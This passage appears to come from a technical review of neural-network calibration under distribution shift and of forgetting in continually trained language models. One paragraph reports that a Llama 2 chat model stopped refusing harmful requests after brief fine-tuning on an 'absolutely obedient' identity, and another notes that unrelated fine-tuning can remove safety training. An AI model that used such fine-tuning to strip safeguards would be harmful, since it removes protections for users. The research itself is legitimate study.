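A badly overconfident system could hardly do this well, so the results are evidence against the idea that AI systems must be overconfident. They are weaker evidence about the underlying models because, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among winners, capping was the practice most strongly correlated with success (0.48).

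A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, shows the benefit of a cap. Suppose a bot gives an event a 99.9% probability and a cap lowers this to 97%. If the event happens, the cap lowers the score by about 0.03 points. If it doesn't, the cap raises the score by 3.4 points. The cap therefore improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more than about 0.9% of the time. The large benefit of capping suggests that the uncapped forecasts are often too extreme. As with temperature scaling, part of the correction happens outside the model.

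### What developers report about current models

It is hard to tell whether the newest models are better calibrated, because developers publish so little about it. In a September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Those reports do include results from dozens of capability and safety tests. OpenAI included calibration results in its GPT-4 report but did not continue the practice. The two researchers present their review as an illustration and say that they may have missed isolated cases.

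AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The blog Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. Differences this large between leading models suggest that developers' choices considerably affect how often a model guesses. The rates don't measure calibration, though, because they don't take into account how confident the model was in each wrong answer.

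## The view that overconfidence is built into the network

A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still give near-certain labels to images that show nothing. Some researchers attribute this to the network's mathematical form, which determines its confidence on inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Meaningless images with near-certain labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with the highest possible confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm started from random images, repeatedly changed them at random, and kept the image that had scored the highest confidence so far for each class. For each of the ten digits, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images of static that a handwritten-digit network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

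A network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds of the search, median confidence across its 1,000 classes was only 22%, although confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of them. The search worked much better when it evolved regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, instead of separate pixels. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Some patterns contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", but people would not have recognised them without the label.

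The researchers' main explanation was that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, so each class gets a region far larger than the part its photographs occupy. The classifier can assign very high confidence to an image deep inside that region even if the image resembles none of those photographs.

The search maximised confidence, so it shows that such images exist but not how often a network would encounter them in use. Training also made a difference for one of the two networks. The group retrained both with the fooling images as an extra class and then evolved new fooling images. The digit network was as easy to fool as before, even after 15 repetitions, but the ImageNet network's median confidence fell from 88% to 12%.

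### Why confidence rises with distance

In networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type, high confidence far from the training data follows from the arithmetic. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as the same units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

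Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward in a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so a line that has left a region can't return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

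$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Let $c$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $j$ is

$$z_c - z_j = \alpha\,(v_c - v_j)\cdot x + (a_c - a_j)$$

The number multiplying $\alpha$ is positive, so the lead grows in proportion to distance. The softmax probability of class $c$ depends only on these leads:

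$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_j)}}$$

As the leads grow, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and $p_c$ approaches 1. With two classes and a logit gap equal to half the distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the network still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at a distance of 40 instead of 20.

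The theorem has few conditions. It covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or similar units, including those that pool neighbouring values. Inputs must be able to grow without limit, and no two classes may have the same $v_k$ in a region, because the gap between them would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues think such a match hardly ever occurs in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem places no condition on the training data, which affect only which class the network ends up predicting in each direction and how quickly its confidence rises.

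Softmax alone doesn't cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed an older design, the radial basis function network, in which each unit responds strongly only to inputs near one stored training example. For inputs far from all the examples, every unit's output is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%.

### Images have limits

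Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, but they tested whether the same construction could still produce high confidence. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range. For the networks trained on each of the four data sets, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the corrected images.

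Confidence on photographs of new things was lower. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on familiar test images, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. The last two figures are much too high, because every answer the network can give for those images is wrong. But the theorem describes only what happens in the limit, so it can't explain why a particular photograph gets 80% rather than 40%.

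Training can lower such figures. The same group trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise, and on the small variations of that noise that raised confidence most. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers but was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs. Scaled-up noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The large drop on house numbers is evidence against the strongest version of the view, in which the training data hardly matter.

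### Transformers have normalised layers

Most recent language models and many image models are transformers, and these contain a step called layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \text{mean}(z)}{\text{sd}(z)}$$

Doubling all the values that enter this step leaves its result unchanged. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that everything computed after the step, including the logits, is bounded. Confidence therefore can't approach 100% just because an input is far from the training data. Batch normalisation, a similar step in many older image networks, guarantees bounded logits only for the training data.

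Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for networks that predict a number instead of a class. They considered infinitely wide networks, a standard simplification, and averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the output grow without limit. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded for every training set. They also trained finite networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, while those without it explained 31%. They stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct, since the true trend may continue beyond the training data.

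The bound can also be too high to be useful. After layer normalisation, $n$ values form a vector of length $\sqrt{n}$. If the final weights for two classes differ by a vector of length $w$, the logit gap can be as large as $w\sqrt{n}$. With 768 values, a $w$ of 0.36 allows a gap of 10, which corresponds to 99.995% confidence. The inputs to a language model also can't be scaled up, because they are tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer's architecture therefore allows near-certainty on new inputs but doesn't guarantee it, so overconfidence in these models needs further explanation.

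### One setting of the weights among many

A more general explanation also applies to networks without ReLUs. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many others may fit the training data equally well. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) argues that ignoring these alternatives is the main cause of the overconfidence in Hein's theorem.

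A classifier with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the logit gap between "cat" and "dog" is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The examples determine $w_1$ but produce no gradient for $w_2$, which keeps its random starting value if there is no penalty on large weights. If that value is 0.5, the new input (0, 10) has a gap of 5, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. If it is −0.5, the classifier fits the training data just as well but gives "dog" 99.3%. Averaging the two predictions gives each class 50%, which reflects what the examples imply about this input much better.

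Bayesian methods apply the same averaging to all possible settings of the weights $\theta$, with more weight on those that the data $D$ make more probable:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

Near the training data the probable settings mostly agree, so averaging changes little. Further away they can disagree, and confidence falls.

### How averaging stops confidence from rising

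Suppose that, across the probable settings of the weights, the logit gap for some input follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A standard approximation gives the average confidence in a two-class problem as

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

The square root works like a temperature that differs from input to input. It is close to 1 where the settings agree and large where they don't. Dividing by it never changes the sign of the gap, so the answer stays the same.

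Far from the data, a ReLU network's logits are linear in distance for each setting of the weights, so the mean gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. The 1 under the square root becomes negligible, and $z$ approaches $\sqrt{8/\pi}\; m/s$, or about $1.6\,m/s$. The table continues the earlier example, with a standard deviation equal to the gap.

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence, one setting | Confidence, averaged |
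|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 82% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 83% |
| Limit | Unlimited | 100% | 83% |

Very far away, almost every setting gives one of the two classes a probability of nearly 100%, so the average approaches the share of settings that favour the winning class. When a bell curve's mean equals its standard deviation, 84% of it lies above zero, so the approximation is one percentage point too low.

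Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a ceiling exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. Let $\varphi$ be the features that the earlier layers pass to the last layer, $\mu$ the average last-layer weights and $\Sigma$ the table of their variances and covariances. The gap is $\mu \cdot \varphi$, which is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|\varphi\|$. Its variance is $\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\varphi$, which is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\varphi\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. Putting both into the formula for $z$, the length of $\varphi$ cancels:

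$$|z| \le \frac{\|\mu\|\,\|\varphi\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}\|\varphi\|^2/8}} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}$$

Distance no longer appears in the formula, so confidence has a limit below 100% however far the input moves. But that limit is low only if the weights are uncertain enough. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the gap, the limit is 99.8%.

### The last-layer Laplace method

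Using this result requires a bell curve for the weights, which the Laplace method builds from a network that has finished training. Like elastic weight consolidation, the method centres the curve on the trained weights and uses the curvature of the loss to set its width. The curve is narrow where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is almost flat.

Doing this for every weight takes a lot of computation, so the version that needs the least covers only the last layer. Kristiadi and colleagues tried this version on several image networks without retraining them. The table gives the average confidence of one network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is random pixels multiplied by 2,000.

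| Input | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test photographs | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| Scaled-up noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% |

The method lowered confidence much more on noise than on house numbers, where the drop was modest. It also lowered confidence on familiar photographs, so the network became only slightly better at telling house numbers from familiar images, with AUROC rising from 95.8% to 96.4%.

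Tuning also contributed to the noise result. The method requires choosing how widely the weights could vary before seeing any data, and a wider range lowers confidence everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the range partly by looking for low confidence on random noise. Even so, the last-layer method failed on a ten-class digit network, which still had 99.9% confidence on the scaled-up noise. The proof covers only two classes, so it doesn't apply to this network. A version of the method covering all the layers reduced the confidence to 55.6%.

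The all-layer method was also much slower. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test images took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method and at least 100 seconds with either all-layer version.

### Ensembles

A more direct approach is to use an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If three networks give an unfamiliar animal 99% "cat", 99% "dog" and 99% "fox", the ensemble gives each class about 33%.

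Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence only if the networks disagree. Far from the training data, each ReLU network is almost certain, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that choose the most popular class. With five members, that share could be 40% or 60%, but the ensemble's confidence approaches 100% if they all choose the same class. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks often agree. They evolved patterns to fool an ensemble of three image networks with different designs, and the networks' average confidence exceeded 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

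### An extra term for single networks

Rashid and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a single network without averaging. They added an extra class that stands for "none of these" and gave it an unusual logit:

$$z_{\text{none}} = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

The extra logit grows with the squares of the features $\varphi_i$, so it must eventually overtake the ordinary logits, which grow in proportion to the features. If an ordinary logit is half the distance and the extra one is 0.01 times the distance squared, they are equal at a distance of 50. The guarantee doesn't help at shorter distances. At a distance of 20, the logits are 10 and 4, and the ordinary class still gets 99.7% of the probability even if a third class has a logit of zero.

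The researchers trained the extra class on 300,000 random images that belonged to none of the ordinary classes, to cover the nearer inputs. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of new images it wrongly accepted. For a CIFAR-10 network, that share was 100% of very distant inputs with ordinary training and zero with the squared term. On more realistic test images, the share fell from 51.1% to 6.0%.

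The second improvement probably came from the extra training images rather than the squared term. An extra class with an ordinary logit, trained on the same images, had an error rate of 5.7% on the realistic tests. It was unreliable only on very distant inputs, where its error rate averaged 20% and varied greatly between runs. The squared term solves the problem that Hein's theorem describes, but training data seems to matter more for realistic inputs.

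### Calibration as conditions get worse

Most real inputs, unlike static or scaled-up noise, belong to the usual classes but come from a different camera or were taken in worse weather. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of methods under such shifts in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity.

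The comparison included dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Leaving it on after training and averaging many predictions for the same input approximates averaging over weights, with less computation. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
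|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout, all layers | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the images were more severely damaged. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well for mild damage but much less well for severe damage. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, it gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction. Ensembles were the most robust overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the advantage of ensembles didn't come simply from having more weights.

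The poor results for last-layer dropout suggest a weakness that other last-layer methods may share. If the earlier layers turn a blurred dog into features typical of a cat, uncertainty in the last layer's weights gives little sign of the error. The results don't refute the findings of Kristiadi's group, who used a different last-layer method and mainly studied inputs far from the training data.

### Tests on current models

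Those results came from older networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, including transformers, and tested them on eight tasks with real changes in conditions instead of artificial damage. The test images included X-rays from other scanners and patient groups, tissue slides with different stains, and wildlife photographs from new places.

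Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, even with only three members, whichever other correction the researchers applied. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which have already trained on large and varied collections of images, were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch. After a further check, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training and not to the models' larger size. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

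The benefit of earlier training is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network's form determines whether it is overconfident, and so is another of the study's findings. For single models, the researchers improved temperature scaling under shift by adding unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten familiar images, to the data used to fit it. But this often made calibration worse on familiar inputs, and it was generally harmful with ensembles.

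Other recent work confirms that corrections fitted on familiar data can fail when the data change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that these corrections improved calibration in current image models under mild corruption but could leave them worse calibrated than before under severe shifts. Even then, the current models had lower calibration errors than older ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under increasing cloud. Temperature scaling left the calibration error on cloudy images essentially unchanged, and ensembles helped only partly. Using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method, as the final classifier roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. None of the three methods fully restored calibration.

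### Objections to the Bayesian remedy

The most practical objection is the extra computing resources required. *UAT-LITE* (2026) notes that an ensemble requires developers to train, store and run several copies of a model. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computation and memory of one network, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Dropout needs only one set of weights, but Ovadia and colleagues ran their image networks 128 times for each input.

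Another objection is that practical methods only approximate the Bayesian average, because nobody can compute $p(\theta \mid D)$ exactly for a large network. The Laplace method describes the neighbourhood of one solution and omits others that training might have reached from a different start. An ensemble includes a few of those, but five or ten networks are a tiny sample. Variational inference, which learns a bell curve for each weight during training, did best in Ovadia's test on shifted digits. But the researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet, and on the advertising data its Brier score was worse than an ordinary network's (0.512 compared with 0.385). Roschewitz and colleagues did not test Bayesian networks, but they cite a 2023 study in which ensembles were more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method.

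Even an exact average could give a wrong answer with high confidence, because averaging lowers confidence only where the probable settings disagree. Networks trained only on cats and dogs might all label a fox as a dog, and averaging them would leave the confidence high. A confidence ceiling of 83% doesn't help much either if every answer is wrong. When Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 new classes, ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

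## Is forgotten knowledge erased, and how much do language models lose?

When a model gets a question wrong that it once got right, it may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but unused. If the knowledge is still there, a little further training can restore it; otherwise, developers would have to teach it again. The difference also matters when developers want to remove a skill, since a skill that is only hidden can come back.

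### Knowledge that a little training restores

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model. They first trained it on statements giving six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, such as a birthday and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally trained it on 20,000 new invented people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the last stage.

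To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so training on one couldn't supply the answers to the other. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in the copy from the end of training. The group calls this "spurious forgetting" because the model had mostly lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, not the knowledge itself.

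Safety training showed the same pattern. A Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights refused every harmful request in a test. After ten training passes through ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity, it refused none. Ten passes through ten examples of refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%.

The early damage came largely from changes in the lowest layers. When the researchers froze those layers, the model kept 44% accuracy on the old questions, compared with 11% after ordinary training and at most 13% with elastic weight consolidation. Replaying a fifth of the old data worked much better, at 77%. Freezing can also interfere with learning when the new task brings new knowledge. In a test of editing facts in a larger Llama model, the success rate was 62% with ordinary training, 71% with one layer frozen after the first task, and 51% with six layers frozen.

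The biography experiment favours the optimistic reading because its question-answering stage taught the model only how to answer questions about facts it already had. The model therefore had little to lose at that stage except the format.

### Which task the model infers

A prompt seldom states its task outright, so a model has to infer it. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan as finding that fine-tuning skews this inference and doesn't erase capabilities. A simple formula expresses the idea:

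$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(\text{right} \mid x, t)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $t$ a task the model might take it for. Suppose a model translates correctly 95% of the time when it treats a prompt as a request for translation, and is always wrong otherwise. If it recognises 90% of such prompts, its accuracy is about 86%. If fine-tuning on another task cuts recognition to 10%, accuracy drops to 9.5%, although the model translates as well as before. A clearer prompt might then restore the skill without any training.

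Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) had similarly found, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few training steps on a related task revived the capabilities underneath. They warned that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

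### A shared shift that hides old facts

A model can even recover old facts while training only on new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as hometowns, came from separate lists with no overlap. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and later declined slowly. Group A never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

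The model represents all questions about hometowns similarly, so training on the new people pushes all the answers towards B's list. Suppose that, for someone in group A, the logits are 6 for Boston (the right answer), 4 for Denver and 3 for Leeds, and only Leeds is on B's list. A shift that adds 4 to every town on B's list raises Leeds to 7, and the model answers "Leeds". But Boston's logit is still higher than Denver's, so removing the shift would restore the right answer.

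Normalised layers can reverse the shift. They fix the size of the internal signal, so a large shared component makes the part specific to each person smaller. Once that part points to the right answers for the new people, training lowers the loss by shrinking the shared component, and the old facts reappear. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, because it came from changes specific to each fact, which subtracting a common shift cannot undo.

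In OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on real text, old facts recovered on their own only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as facts about invented people. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at their manufacturer, recall of the old facts kept falling. In both cases, removing one direction from each weight table's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model still stored the old facts, though it comes from a single pretrained model.

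### Reading old knowledge from inside a network

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features while the network's weights stay fixed. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy on an old task after the network trains on a new one. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting "shallow" if a probe can recover the lost knowledge and "deep" if it can't. In their image classifiers, replaying a small store of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger store. Networks already trained on large image collections showed almost no deep forgetting.

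Probe results can overstate what a network has retained, because the probe itself is trained. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies the deliberate removal of a class from an image classifier, and includes a network retrained without that class. This network never gave the class as an answer, yet a probe on its features still identified the class 45% of the time, evidently because features learned for other classes were useful for this one. Probe results therefore show retained knowledge only if the probe does better than it would on a network that never had that knowledge.

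Hess (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raises a related objection. Suppose a probe scores 60% before a network learns a task, 80% afterwards and 65% after the next task. The loss is only 15 points, but that is three quarters of what the network gained from learning the task. By this measure, forgetting in the features tended to be as catastrophic as forgetting in the answers.

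*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) falls between the two positions. A linear realignment of the features restored most of the accuracy on the first of two image tasks. But recovery was incomplete for every training method except one, which suggests that some information was gone.

### What would count as erasure

Knowledge is erased if a model that once had it does no better on a probe, and relearns it no faster, than a model that never had it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched to another, imitating children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy at predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model received scrambled audio (25.4%). But models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it, so some traces remained,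 mainly in the lowest layers, which handle basic sounds. The saving was small, and the models had to relearn most of the language.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that a model stopped producing certain patterns long before it lost the ability to interpret them. They trained the model on an invented grammar in which each symbol had, for example, six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but it could still interpret them in a prompt until it had undergone orders of magnitude more training. At about the same time as that ability faded, the model began to lose the knowledge that the expansions meant the same thing. Its internal features for an omitted expansion had been nearly identical to those for the remaining ones, but they began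 to drift towards the difference normally seen between separate symbols.

The two losses depend differently on the step size $\eta$. The model stops producing the old rules through steps that all push the same way, so $t$ steps cover a distance of about $\eta t$. The internal loss comes from random noise in the updates, and $t$ random steps typically cover only $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The times needed to cover a distance $d$ are therefore

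$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \sim \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{internal}} \sim \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Halving the step size doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the internal knowledge does. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss of internal knowledge. A model that learned two human languages and then trained on only one showed a similar gap between losing the behaviour and losing the knowledge.

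Weight decay also speeds up the internal loss. Lanzillotta's group proved that, late in training and without replay, the average signal of an old class shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ each step, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 37% of the signal is left after 20,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the network responds to old classes as it does to classes it has never seen, and this assumption matched their measurements. Erasure should also occur in the nearly full models that Marek and colleagues studied, since these had no room for new information. However, the group measured only what the models could still predict.

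Short fine-tuning therefore seems mostly to hide knowledge, while very long training can also gradually damage the internal features that support it. The most detailed evidence for this slower loss comes from models trained on an artificial grammar, so it may not apply to large commercial models.

### Counting the answers that models lose

Users get wrong answers whether the knowledge is hidden or erased. Harmon and colleagues measured these losses by testing nearly 30 language models before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Comparing the answers question by question revealed changes that averages hid. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Llama 3.1 8B went from right to wrong on 10.8% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11.4%. Its average score barely moved, although more than a fifth of the outcomes had changed. A law firm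 that relied on the model for one kind of question could have found that it no longer answered those questions correctly.

These figures include the correction for lucky guesses. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. The corrected loss is

$$0.10 - \frac{1-0.80}{4-1}\,(1-0.70) = 0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$$

The table gives corrected results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as percentages of all questions in a subject.

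| Further training | Model | Lost, all subjects | Lost, culture | Lost, knowledge | Lost, maths | Gained, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large body of code | Qwen2.5 Coder | 7.6 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Large body of mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math | 12.9 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
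| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama | 9.3 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, much varied data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, much mathematics | OpenMath2 | 28.8 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 4.2 |

Losses below 10% count as low in the survey and those from 10% to 20% as moderate, so most of these models had low or moderate losses overall. The largest losses in every row were in culture. But "culture" covers only two tasks, judging statements about sport and recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and reading short stories. The table therefore doesn't establish that models lose cultural knowledge in general.

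The large loss in OpenMath2 fits a wider pattern in which models trained on a narrow subject, such as code or mathematics, generally forgot more than models trained on a mixture. Training on a small amount of data left most old abilities intact but added little outside mathematics.

Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was probably still in the models. Specialised coding models sometimes buried the right answer in a block of code, or gave a number when the test required a letter. The Qwen coding models appeared to forget much more when the researchers asked questions directly than when they first showed the models a few worked examples. Harmon's group therefore used worked examples for all base models, but they warn that even their corrected figure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

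### Larger models lose a smaller share

Instruction tuning made the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forget the answers to 8.5% of the questions, and the 32-billion-weight model 6.7%. The gap is wider relative to what each model could answer before tuning. After correcting for guesses, that was 50.2% of the questions for the smaller model and 72.3% for the larger one, so they lost about 17% and 9% of the answers they had.

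The raw losses in coding, from the smallest to the largest of four models, were 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%, with no clear trend. As a share of what each model had known, they fell steadily from 13% to 9%. This agrees with the finding by Marek's group that larger models forget less when their initial performance is equal. However, Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that, between 1 and 7 billion weights, larger models forgot more. The benefit of size also seems uneven, since losses in culture did not shrink consistently as models grew.

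### Averaging the old and new weights

Model merging tries to recover lost skills by averaging the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Model merging needs no old data or further training, but it did not reliably reduce forgetting in the survey. Merging slightly improved OpenThinker overall, but the merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words or numbers without giving an answer. A merged coding model kept neither the original model's broad knowledge nor the specialist model's skills.

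The likely reason is how far the weights had moved. The change was 1.8% of the size of the original weights for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the coding model. Averaging two good sets of weights can produce a useless network if they are far apart. For instance, a network that computes $w_1w_2x$ gives the same output when both weights are 1 as when both are −1, but averaging the two sets makes both weights zero, so the output is always zero. Harmon and colleagues merged only two sets of weights at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more, so merging may work better in other conditions.

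### The conflict over reinforcement learning

The survey found no systematic difference in forgetting between models trained with reinforcement learning and those trained on example answers. This conflicts with controlled experiments such as those in *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting.

Differences in how much the models learned could explain part of the conflict. The controlled experiments compared the two methods at similar levels of new skill, but the survey compared finished models, some of which had hardly changed. Intellect-2, which used reinforcement learning, lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%, so its low forgetting is weak evidence about the method.

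Two of the larger models are better matched. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and R1 Distill Qwen 32B, which learned from another model's answers, both started from Qwen2.5 32B. QwQ lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%, while R1 Distill lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%. Unequal skill can't easily explain why their losses are so close. Their size might explain it, since they are four times as large as the largest models in the controlled comparisons, and larger models tend to lose less anyway.

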